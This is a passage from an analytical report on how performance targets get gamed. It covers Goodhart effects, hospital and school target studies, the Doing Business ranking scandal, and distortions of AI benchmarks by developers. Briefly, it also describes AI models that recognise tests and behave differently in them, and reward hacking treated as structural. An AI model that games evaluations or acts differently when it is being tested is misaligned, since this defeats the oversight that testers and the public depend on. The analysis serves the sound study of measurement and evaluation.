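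It is unclear how often real errors have such thick tails. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know this in advance, because that would require knowing the true goal, and that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The first claim is more convincing than the second, because not knowing how thick a tail is gives no reason to assume that it is thick. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the tails of reward models used to train chatbots and found results consistent with thin tails, but they warn that future rewards may differ. A thin tail also does not guarantee safety when the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse one such case, in which a thinner tail makes the goal deteriorate faster.

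For a tracker, the practical concern is anything that could give an unsafe model a nearly perfect score, such as a flaw in automatic scoring or a filter that detects the test questions. Ordinary disagreement between human graders is much less worrying.

### Effort follows the measure

So far, someone has only had to choose among fixed models, but developers can also change what they work on. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of their examples is paying teachers according to test scores. Teachers paid this way may work harder on the basic skills in the test but spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

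Suppose there is one measured task and one unmeasured task. If the measure is exact, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward on the measured task amounts to

reward = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × amount of it that each extra unit of measured work displaces)

An hour of measured work might be worth 1 to an employer, and an hour of unmeasured work 2. If each extra hour of measured work displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, the best reward for measured work is 1 − (2 × 0.5) = 0. If it displaces more, the employer would do better to discourage measured work. When workers dislike risk, noise in the measure is another reason to keep the reward weak.

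Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why people who renovate their homes seldom pay builders a bonus for finishing on time. Lateness is easy to measure, but attention to detail isn't. If a builder can freely shift effort from care to speed, and a job done without any care is worthless, a fixed fee is best. This assumes the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. Similarly, a weak reward suits a developer that already cares about safety, but it won't do much to change one that doesn't.

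A small example shows how the score can rise while safety falls. A developer has 100 safety researchers. Some work on the refusal test that a tracker publishes, and the rest look for dangers that no tracker measures. Each kind of work contributes the square root of the number of people doing it, so the first few people achieve the most:

total safety = √(people on measured work) + √(people on unmeasured work)

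The tracker shows only the first term. An even split gives the greatest total safety. To see how pressure changes the split, we can use a model from *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026). In this model, the developer puts a weight of λ on its score and 1 − λ on total safety.

| Weight on the score (λ) | People on measured / unmeasured work | Published score | Total safety | Extra staff needed to restore total safety |
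|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 | None |
| 1/3 | 69 / 31 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 4% |
| 2/3 | 90 / 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 | 25% |
| 1 | 100 / 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100% |

When λ rises from 0 to 2/3, the published score rises by 34 per cent and total safety falls by 11 per cent, even though every figure is accurate. The last column assumes that the developer divides any new staff in the same proportions. A 4 per cent increase in staff would make up for the small loss of safety under mild pressure, but a much larger increase would be needed under heavy pressure.

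Wang and Huang prove that a developer in their model always puts too little effort into whatever nobody measures, and they conclude that reward hacking is structural, not a bug that can be fixed. But they compare this developer with one that perfectly shares the public's goal, and they give both the same fixed amount of effort. Measurement therefore can't do any good in their model, because it can't lead anyone to work harder or care more. These assumptions are reasonable for studying a trained AI model with limited computing power, but they make the result a poor guide to whether a tracker would improve safety at a company that had been neglecting it.

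They also argue that the problem gets worse as AI agents use more tools, because the tools interact. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 things to check (10 tools and 45 pairs), and 20 tools create 210 (20 tools and 190 pairs). Two tests per tool would cover 36 per cent of these with 10 tools and 19 per cent with 20. This assumes that each test covers only one thing, but a test of a whole job, such as booking a trip, can check many interactions at once.

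Rankings add pressure because a company can fall in the rankings without getting any worse. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) examines machine learning contests on the website Kaggle. It argues that contestants put too much effort into mechanical ways of raising their scores, which AI has made easy, and too little into the creative work that organisers want.

### What pass marks and moving targets do

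Suppose a regulator requires every model to refuse at least 90 per cent of harmful requests. Developers whose models score 87 or 88 have a strong reason to improve them slightly, and very little reason to continue past 90. Scores will therefore tend to bunch just above 90, with a gap just below. Bunching shows that developers care about the threshold, but they may have reached it honestly.

A developer may also have reached a 90 per cent threshold by luck. A model that refuses 89 per cent of harmful requests overall has about a one-in-six chance of scoring at least 90 per cent on a random set of 1,000. If its developer can try ten fresh sets and report the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 84 per cent.

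A pass mark also encourages companies to neglect models that are far from it. Suppose a company has one model that refuses 60 per cent of harmful requests and another that refuses 88 per cent. With a month's work, its engineers could raise the first to 75 per cent or the second to 91. Improving the first would prevent 150 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests, compared with 30 for the second, but only improving the second would turn a fail into a pass. Letter grades have the same effect. In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, a tiny improvement would have earned OpenAI a C+, while Mistral could almost have doubled its score and still got an F.

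If next year's target depends on this year's result, companies may delay improvements, which economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose the target for a model's refusal rate is 90 per cent this year, and next year's target will be two points above this year's result. A developer with a safeguard that would raise the rate to 95 per cent could introduce it now and face a target of 97, or stay at 90 and introduce it next year, when the target would be 92. Waiting is easier for the developer but leaves users without the safeguard for a year. The developer has less reason to wait if the regulator fixes several years of targets in advance, or if it expects its rivals to overtake it.

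### When an imperfect target is still worth having

None of this shows that imperfect targets usually do more harm than good. They should be compared with what companies would do without them, which may be very little. In the regressional example, a model chosen for its score of 3 had an expected safety of 1.5, half its score but well above the average of zero.

The measured work may also be useful in itself. If a company fixes a flaw that lets strangers extract its users' passwords, the users benefit even if the company only wanted a better grade. Measured work can make unmeasured work easier too. For example, a logging system built to meet a deadline for reporting incidents might help engineers discover new kinds of failure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the displacement is then negative, so the best reward is higher than the measured work alone would justify.

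Gaming also costs money. Suppose a company could raise its score through real improvements for $2 million or by rigging the test for $500,000. Rigging is cheaper, but a 20 per cent chance of a $10 million penalty would raise its expected cost to $2.5 million, more than the cost of honest work. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when manipulation wastes resources, the best reward balances that waste against the real work the reward encourages. Cheap manipulation is therefore a reason to weaken the reward or improve the checks.

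*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a related argument about AI agents. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing an imperfect goal will cause a catastrophe unless the goal contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. Under certain conditions, however, an agent whose capabilities are limited enough can improve on the present even if its goal contains only a little of this information, a result the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law". The proof shows that a suitable imperfect goal exists, but a particular designer may not have found it. Still, the result supports using imperfect measures with restraint, and with more care as those being measured get better at exploiting them.

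### Telling improvement from gaming

Both improvement and gaming can raise a score. To tell them apart, Courty and Marschke (2004), in *A General Test of Gaming*, proposed comparing the correlation between a measure and the true goal before and after the measure starts to matter. If the correlation falls, they infer gaming, and they found evidence of this in data from a public-sector organisation. The published version, *A general test for distortions in performance measures* (2008), uses "distortions" instead of "gaming", which is a better term because a lower correlation doesn't show intent.

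The correlation between score and safety can also fall while safety is improving. In the earlier example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71. If the weaker developers catch up and the variance of true safety falls to a quarter of what it was, the correlation falls to 0.45, although no model has become less safe. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe another harmless case, which they call "benign". As selection gets stricter, the score becomes almost useless for ranking the remaining models, but their average safety keeps rising. A test for gaming should therefore include all the models, not just the top scorers, and measure the level of safety as well as the correlation.

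A test of whether pressure has weakened a measure's correlation with its goal should also compare companies that face the new pressure with similar ones that don't, since other events may change the correlation. *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* does this for a measure of company profit.

Because nobody can observe an AI model's true safety, the best substitute is a second set of measurements that the developer has no reason or opportunity to target. Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests on both a public test and a held-out test, and answers 90 per cent of harmless requests. The tracker then starts publishing the model's score on the public test, which rises to 95 per cent.

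| Public test | Held-out test | Harmless requests answered | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 90% | The model has improved |
| 95% | 81% | 90% | The developer has trained it on the public questions or manipulated the test |
| 95% | 94% | 65% | The model has become over-cautious |

The first result would be good evidence of improvement unless the model recognised both tests and behaved differently in ordinary use. Real results will often be mixed. If the public score rose by 15 points and the held-out score by 5, about a third of the apparent gain would have carried over to questions the developer had not seen.

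## What targets did in hospitals, schools and governments

Public services provide the best evidence of how often organisations game their targets. Governments have imposed the same target on hundreds of hospitals or schools and punished those that missed it. Researchers could later check the results against death rates, patient surveys and fresh exams. The English health targets of the 2000s shortened waits and may well have saved lives, but they also led some ambulance services to alter their recorded response times.

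### Long waits in England and Scotland

In 2000 the English government announced that by March 2001 nobody should wait more than 18 months for a non-emergency hospital admission, such as a hip replacement. The limit then fell in steps to six months by the end of 2005. The government published each hospital's results, gave successful managers more freedom and could dismiss unsuccessful ones. Critics called this regime "targets and terror". Scotland, which had shared England's health policy until 1999, then kept a 12-month limit that was at first stricter than England's, and lowered it to nine months only in 2003–04. But Scotland had no comparable penalties and published no waits for individual hospitals.

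*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared how waiting times changed in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004.

| Position in the distribution of waits | Estimated effect of the English targets |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile (short waits) | +0.9 days |
| 25th percentile | +1.1 days |
| Median | +1.0 days (could be chance) |
| 75th percentile | −11.4 days |
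| 90th percentile (long waits) | −55.4 days |
| Average | −12.7 days |

The longest waits fell by nearly two months, while patients with short waits waited about a day longer. English hospitals admitted 11 per cent more non-emergency patients relative to Scotland, so they did not shorten the queue simply by turning people away. They treated as many emergency patients as before and did not send people home sooner.

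Deaths within 30 days of admission in England fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average rate of about 1.7 per cent. This is reassuring, but a waiting-list target can hardly have prevented a fifth of these deaths. Something else was probably improving in English hospitals, and it may also have shortened waits.

Propper and colleagues compared hospitals within England, measuring the pressure on each by the share of patients on its list who would exceed the waiting-time limit by the end of the quarter unless treated. When that share rose by one percentage point, admissions rose by just under 1 per cent, but suspensions from the list rose by about 2 per cent and removals by nearly 3 per cent. A suspension paused the waiting time of patients who were unfit for surgery or could not attend, and a removal took patients off the list. Hospitals under more pressure therefore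 treated more patients but also excluded more from the waiting-time count.

Death rates did not rise with the pressure, and Propper and colleagues concluded that the suspensions and removals were either good list management or too few to affect patients' health overall. They admit that their measures of quality are crude. A patient who waits an extra six months for a new hip may be in pain throughout, but death rates would not show this because the delay is very rarely fatal.

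Waits did not pile up just below the limit, even though theory predicts this distortion. This was probably because the limit kept falling. A hospital that let patients wait 14 months under a 15-month limit would have breached the limit when it dropped to 12. Propper and colleagues also suggest that announcing the targets years ahead encouraged hospitals to reorganise instead of relying on quick fixes.

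Scotland's figures were misleading as well, although its managers had much less to fear. An earlier paper, *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007), found that Scotland's published statistics left out patients who had deferred treatment or whom doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002 these patients made up 28 per cent of everyone waiting. The published figures showed almost nobody waiting over a year, but under English rules Scotland would have missed its own target. Whichever data the paper used, the share of patients waiting over six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the targets from that of the penalties, because England introduced them together.

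### What the official clocks missed

The official wait began when a hospital decided to admit a patient, so hospitals could take longer to decide. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues of English hospital records from 2006 to 2009. Official waits fell drastically, but patients' total wait for hospital treatment did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before they joined the list.

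OHE, a health economics research organisation, says the limit was cut to 18 weeks in 2008, so this was a later and tougher stage of the policy. It therefore doesn't refute the earlier gains. But Propper and colleagues also measured waits from the decision to admit, so they would have missed a similar shift if it had already begun. Some of the longer work-ups may have been useful, for example if doctors ran tests they would otherwise have run later, but patients still had to wait just as long.

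Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, used reports from inspectors, auditors and a parliamentary committee as evidence of cruder methods of gaming targets. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. By the end of 2002–03, when the target counted towards their published star ratings, even the worst managed nearly 70 per cent.

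Inspectors found evidence that a third of the ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of responses falls gradually from one minute to the next. In the suspicious records, it rose sharply just before eight minutes and then dropped, which strongly suggests that staff had rewritten times of eight to nine minutes. A service that reached 68 per cent of emergencies within eight minutes could report 76 per cent if another 8 per cent took eight to nine minutes and staff rewrote those times. Services also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

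The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In a later spot check of 41 trusts, the Audit Commission found deliberate misreporting at three and errors at 19.

In the worst case of harm that Bevan and Hood describe, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients without falsifying any figures. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision as a result over two years, and probably more.

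Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed their targets at 7 to 33 per cent, a range of findings from different investigations rather than an estimate of how common gaming was. The lower figure matches the three misreporting trusts out of 41, and the upper one comes from the ambulance services. They noted that nobody audited the data systematically, so most of the evidence emerged by luck. They argued that the government was content with this because it wanted the reported improvements as much as the managers did.

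Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could tell how much of the improvement was genuine. The comparison with Scotland later resolved much of this uncertainty for waiting lists. But the two were right that the overall star ratings could badly mislead patients. A study they cite found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

### The four-hour limit in emergency departments

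Another English target required emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours. Hospitals had been preparing for it before it came fully into force at the end of 2004. According to Bevan and Hood, the share of patients who spent longer than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004.

In patient surveys, 69 per cent said in 2002–03 that they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department, and 77 per cent said so in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96 per cent. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but their answers suggest that the improvement was real but smaller than the official figures implied. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them in time. Others met a related target, for finding patients a bed within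 12 hours, by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, checked whether such problems were widespread, using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England from 2003 to 2006. In the working paper, they distinguished between neglecting whatever the target didn't cover (roughly, goal substitution) and making waits look shorter than they were (roughly, manipulation). They found dramatic improvements in waits and no evidence of either side effect. This is better evidence about the typical hospital than a collection of scandals, but data on whole hospitals can easily miss a few patients stuck in an ambulance.

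Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found a side effect and a much larger benefit. The target covered all of England, so they had no comparison group, and they had no systematic record of waits before it began. They instead used a method called bunching. Without a target, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly from minute to minute, but it spikes just before four hours and drops sharply afterwards. They drew a smooth curve through the rest of the data to estimate how long the patients in the spike would otherwise have stayed.

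They estimated that the target saved affected patients 21 minutes on average. A 2019 draft by Gruber and colleagues adds that patients whom the target moved from after the deadline to before it saved 59 minutes. To meet the deadline, doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to wards. The extra patients received so little treatment there that many seem to have been admitted only to meet the target. The extra admissions raised the government's payments to hospitals for ward care by about 5 per cent.

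Even so, deaths within 30 days among affected patients were 14 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. After a year the reduction was 3 per cent, mainly because more patients had died of other causes by then. Suppose that without the target, 20 patients in 1,000 would have died within a month and 80 within a year. The target would then have prevented 2.8 deaths in the first month, and 2.4 of those patients would still have been alive after a year.

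The estimate depends on the patients staff hurried through being no healthier than the others. Gruber and colleagues compared the two groups' recorded characteristics and found little difference, but doctors notice things they don't record. If staff tended to hurry the patients who looked least ill, some of the apparent reduction in deaths is not real.

Gruber and colleagues attribute the benefit to shorter waits rather than the extra admissions. Deaths fell most in the patient groups whose waits fell most, but not in those whose admissions rose most. They concede in their VoxEU summary that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect.

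Other evidence partly supports the idea that long waits are dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* describes a study of more than five million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, used similar findings to argue against NHS England's plan to abolish the target. But departments with long waits may have other problems, and even if waiting eight hours is dangerous, four may not be the right limit. Australia also introduced a four-hour target, and according to Open Forum, a study of 16 hospitals there found less overcrowding but no clear effect on deaths within 30 days. English targets probably saved some lives, but it would be rash to expect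 a 14 per cent reduction elsewhere.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

Unlike emergency departments, which have to take whoever arrives, heart surgeons can decline to operate. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish each hospital's and surgeon's death rate after coronary bypass surgery. About 2 per cent of bypass patients died, so a third death in 100 operations would raise a surgeon's rate by half. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. In principle this protected surgeons who took difficult cases, but only if the adjustment was accurate and surgeons trusted it.

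In a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein, 63 per cent of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons said the state's report cards had made them less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients. The survey did not measure whom surgeons actually treated, so Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used the records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in states that had no report cards.

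They also compared bypass patients with everyone who had a heart attack. Surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack, so if bypass patients became healthier while heart attack patients did not, surgeons were probably selecting healthier people. Dranove and colleagues found this pattern when they measured illness by patients' hospital spending in the previous year. Sicker patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to them, which was a benefit. But overall, the report cards led to more spending and worse health, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

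Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) had reached a much more favourable conclusion about New York. Among elderly patients, deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33 per cent from 1987 to 1992, compared with 19 per cent nationally. They also found that New York patients were no more likely than before to leave the state for surgery, and that elderly people were more likely to have a bypass after a heart attack.

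These findings can be reconciled. Death rates among people who have surgery will fall if surgeons avoid the sickest, so the 33 per cent figure isn't enough to resolve the disagreement. The number of operations could rise at the same time if the additional patients were relatively healthy. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by following everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. But they studied only two states with report cards, for a few years, and had to infer how ill people were from spending. Their evidence that surgeons selected patients seems stronger than their conclusion about the policy as a whole, since improvements in surgery might take longer to appear than refusals to operate.

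### Answer sheets and pass marks in Chicago

Chicago provides unusually good evidence of outright cheating. In 1996 the city began holding back pupils who did badly in standardised tests and putting low-scoring schools on probation. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers or other staff who had changed their pupils' answers.

They combined two signs of cheating. The first was a sharp rise in a class's scores one year, followed by stagnation or a fall the next, since pupils who have really learned something should keep most of it. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as several weak pupils giving the same correct answers to a run of hard questions but getting easy ones wrong.

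Either sign can occur innocently. An excellent teacher might raise scores for a year, and pupils who have just studied the same topic may answer alike. But the two should rarely coincide by chance. If 5 per cent of honest classes showed each sign independently, only 0.25 per cent would show both. Jacob and Levitt found far more classes with both signs than chance could explain. From the excess, they estimated that serious cheating happened in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. Teachers who gave pupils extra time or varied the answers they changed would have escaped detection.

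Jacob and Levitt were able to test their method in 2002, when the school system let them choose more than a hundred classrooms to retest, with teachers kept away from the answer sheets. Scores fell by more than a year's worth of learning on average in the classes they suspected, but hardly changed in classes they had picked at random or because the teacher seemed to have earned good results honestly. The retest makes this unusually convincing evidence of manipulation. It also suggests that most teachers did not cheat, at least not in this way, even though their schools were under pressure.

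Other teachers apparently responded to the pass mark without breaking any rules. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied a 2002 federal law that judged schools by how many pupils reached a set standard. Chicago's fifth-graders had taken the same state test the year before, when much less depended on it, so Neal and Schanzenbach could compare pupils under the new law with earlier pupils who had similar third-grade scores.

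Pupils in the middle of the range did noticeably better in reading and maths after the law took effect, but the weakest pupils did not. The same thing had happened after the city's 1996 reform. The group of pupils who gained changed when the standard did, which suggests teachers were concentrating on children who were close to passing. Schools got no credit for bringing a child from far below the standard to just below it. The middle group's gains may well have been real learning.

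### A ranking that governments worked to climb

From 2003 the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports compared how easily a local company could do things such as register or get a building permit from the authorities. The Bank soon began ranking economies on the results each year, eventually covering 190 of them. The Bank had no power to punish a government for a low rank.

Governments still responded to the World Bank's ranking. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, found that states carried out more reforms once the Bank ranked them publicly, and chose reforms that would improve their position. In a survey experiment, the ranking also changed how professional investors viewed countries, which gave governments a good reason to care about their rank. India set up a drive across several ministries to climb the ranking, and rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in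 the 2020 edition.

Some of these reforms surely helped businesses, but the ranking measured only part of what businesses experience. For India it covered two cities, Delhi and Mumbai, so the government could rise in the ranking without changing anything for a firm in Chennai. The reports also described what the rules required of a hypothetical standard company. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the reports with surveys of real firms and found that the official times had little relation to how long firms waited. A government could therefore climb the ranking by rewriting its laws without making its officials any faster.

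In 2020 the Bank suspended the reports after staff reported irregularities in the data, and it later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. WilmerHale reported in September 2021 that China had fallen from 78th to 85th in a draft of the 2018 edition. Chinese officials had complained about their ranking, and the Bank was hoping for China's support in raising more capital. According to WilmerHale, staff went back over the data after pressure from senior management and changed several of China's inputs, and China was 78th again in the published report.

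The investigators thought the pressure had come from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. Georgieva, who by then was running the International Monetary Fund, denied doing anything wrong. The fund's board kept her in the post and said the evidence did not conclusively show that she played an improper role. WilmerHale also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. The Bank discontinued *Doing Business* on the day it published the findings. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, draws on surveys of firms as well as experts.

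In this case the manipulation happened inside the Bank, which produced the ranking. The Chinese government didn't need to falsify anything, because the Bank wanted something from it. The Bank also sold advice to governments that wanted to improve their scores. The ranking's influence gave governments a reason to lobby the Bank, and the complicated scoring left its staff many small choices that could move a country up or down. The known irregularities affected only a few countries, so they don't overturn the evidence that governments carried out reforms to improve their rank.

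### How often targets work

Individual cases can't show how well targets work in general, because researchers tend to study scandals and striking successes. Gerrish (2016), in *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations*, combined 2,188 estimates from 49 studies of public organisations that measured performance and used the results to manage. The average effect was positive but small. Organisations that followed recommended practices did better, and in the higher-quality studies the effect for these organisations was two to three times as large.

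A small positive average fits the cases above reasonably well, but it shouldn't be too reassuring. If a study judges performance by the same figure that managers are under pressure to improve, gaming that figure will look like better performance. Combining thousands of such estimates does not remove the problem. The classification below therefore gives most weight to evidence that the organisations did not produce themselves.

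| Case | Classification | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| English waits for hospital admission, to 2004 | Mostly real improvement, with some manipulation of lists | Nobody measured the harm to suspended or removed patients |
| English waits, 2006–2009 | Goal substitution at best, because total waits did not fall | Some of the longer work-ups may have helped patients |
| Ambulance response times | Real improvement at some services, and manipulation at about a third | Nobody knows how much faster the ambulances really became |
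| Delayed follow-up appointments for eye patients | Goal substitution | It happened at one hospital |
| Four-hour limit | Real improvement, with manipulation through placeholder admissions | Staff may have hurried healthier patients |
| Bypass report cards | Goal substitution, through the choice of easier patients | Surgery may also have improved |
| Changed answers in Chicago | Manipulation | The true rate is probably higher than the estimate |
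| Pupils near the pass mark | Real improvement for some pupils, and goal substitution at the expense of others | Part of the gain may be practice at the test |
| Reforms prompted by *Doing Business* | Real changes to rules, and goal substitution where practice did not follow | Governments might have made some of the reforms anyway |
| China's data in *Doing Business* | Manipulation by the measuring organisation | Who ordered it is in dispute |

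### From 155 hospital trusts to nine AI companies

The clearest lesson for AI is that people who record their own results may alter them. Ambulance services timed their own journeys and Chicago's teachers handled their own pupils' answer sheets, and some people in both groups changed the records. AI developers run many of the tests on their own models, so they face similar temptations. The hospital and school evidence is a poor guide to how many developers would give in to them. The pressures are different, and the AI Safety Index covers nine companies, so one company's decision would change the proportion by a ninth.

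Goal substitution should also occur with AI safety indicators. A developer that improved its refusal rate while neglecting an unmeasured danger would be doing much the same as the hospital that delayed its eye patients.

The size of the benefits is much less likely to carry over. English hospital managers could lose their jobs over a missed target, whereas a company that gets an F in the AI Safety Index may lose nothing. The cases of *Doing Business* and the Wisconsin hospitals suggest that publicity can work without formal penalties. But governments cared about the *Doing Business* ranking because they thought investors used it. An AI tracker would probably need similar influence over customers, investors or regulators, which would also strengthen the incentive to cheat.

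Researchers would also find it harder to tell whether an AI tracker had worked. Those who studied England's hospitals could compare them with unrated hospitals in Scotland, compare 155 English hospital trusts with one another, and check whether more patients died. AI trackers have no unrated comparison group and no count of the harms that matter most, so the only observable improvement may be models failing tests less often.

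Because there are only nine developers, an auditor with enough money and access could examine all of them every year, whereas the Audit Commission could spot-check only 41 trusts. Testers can also repeat Chicago's experiment more easily with AI models, because they can give a model new questions without having to arrange a retest for a hundred classes of children.

*Doing Business* resembles an AI tracker more closely than the hospitals or schools do. Its staff made complicated judgments about a limited number of powerful governments, some of which could help or hurt the World Bank. An AI tracker may likewise depend on the companies it rates for access to models, survey answers or paid work. Gray Swan, for example, sells testing to frontier developers. A company that falls in a draft ranking could use that dependence to press for a change.

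## How developers and models distort AI measurements

AI developers have tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best score. Meta once entered a popular ranking with a version of Llama 4 that the public could not download. Most of the good evidence that developers distort measurements comes from rankings of what models can do, where a high place is valuable advertising. The evidence from safety tests is mainly about distortion by the models. Many models now recognise tests and may behave differently in them, which can make them look safer or more dangerous than they are in ordinary use.

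### Private tests and published scores

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, converts the votes into chess-style ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that LMArena let a few developers test unreleased models anonymously and publish only the ratings they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

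This would help a developer even if all its variants were equally good, because some would be lucky. If each of 27 identical variants took part in 3,000 evenly matched contests, the standard error of each rating would be about 6.3 points, and the highest of the 27 would on average be about two standard errors too high:

expected best rating = true rating + (2.0 × 6.3) ≈ true rating + 13

A model with a 13-point lead over another would win about 52 per cent of contests between them, compared with 50 per cent if they were rated equally. Users would hardly notice the difference, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, a gap of 17 points.

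Some developers also got far more data from the website than others. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open models together received 30 per cent. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of this data, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test with similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors. It said that its policy on private testing was public, that submitting more models than another developer is not unfair, and that ArenaHard is not the ranking itself. It rejected calls to publish ratings for unreleased models because outsiders could not check them, but agreed to change how it selects models for contests.

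The point about ArenaHard is fair, since a large gain there needn't mean a large gain in the ranking. Private testing is harder to defend, because readers can't tell how much of a high rating is luck unless they know how many variants the developer tried. LMArena could publish that number without revealing any unreleased model's rating. Asking the public which variant it prefers is ordinary product development, and if the developer releases that variant, much of its high rating may be deserved. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and that is a reason to check their figures. But whoever does the study, the highest of 27 ratings is likely to be partly luck.

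### A special version of Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1,417, which ranked second. Meta said in the announcement that an "experimental chat version" had earned the rating. It had tuned that version for conversation, which is what the website's visitors vote on. LMArena later tested the version that anyone could download, which ranked 32nd.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. It published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could compare the answers, and it revised its rules to prevent a repeat. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on benchmark questions.

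Meta manipulated the test conditions by entering a special version of Maverick, even though it disclosed doing so. The disclosure makes this less dishonest than Volkswagen's emissions software, but a company that chose Maverick from the ranking would still have got a different model from the one voters liked. Private testing and the special version also made each other worse. A developer that tests 27 variants and releases the winner at least gives the public the model that earned the ranking, which Meta did not do.

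### A coding test with faulty answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model proposes a fix for each one, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI helped produce the benchmark in 2024, and for a long time it was the standard measure of how well models can program. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it no longer measured the ability of the best models.

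The audit found two faults that push scores in opposite directions. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training (known as contamination), so they could have passed by remembering solutions instead of working them out. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

OpenAI's audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The 362 problems it did not audit may include more, but probably a smaller share, because models usually solved them. An excellent programmer could fail the flawed problems through no fault of their own, while a model that remembered the published fixes could pass. Once models have solved most of the fair problems, further progress is more likely to come from memory, so the benchmark became least reliable when developers were competing over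 the last few points.

The contamination could have happened without cheating, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where the problems and their solutions are freely available. A developer can try to filter them out, but copies and discussions are easy to miss. Still, a developer would be careless to keep advertising the score after discovering the contamination.

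### Safeguards that change the score

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards refused some test questions or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 per cent. A tester who didn't notice the fallbacks would have published a result for Fable 5 that partly or wholly reflected Opus 4.8's performance.

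Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 and released it again with an additional filter for cybersecurity requests. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the new release scored 54.8 per cent on Mercor's software engineering benchmark, roughly 10 points less than in June. Mercor blames the filter, which also catches harmless programming requests and sends them to Opus 4.8, a model that scores 45.3 per cent. If Fable 5 would score 65 per cent on its own, sending half of the tasks to Opus would be enough to explain the fall:

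(0.5 × 65) + (0.5 × 45) = 55

The lower score is accurate for customers, who also get the filter, but it doesn't mean the underlying model has become worse at programming. Anthropic also lost points on a capability ranking for adding a safeguard, which gives developers an unfortunate incentive to leave safeguards out.

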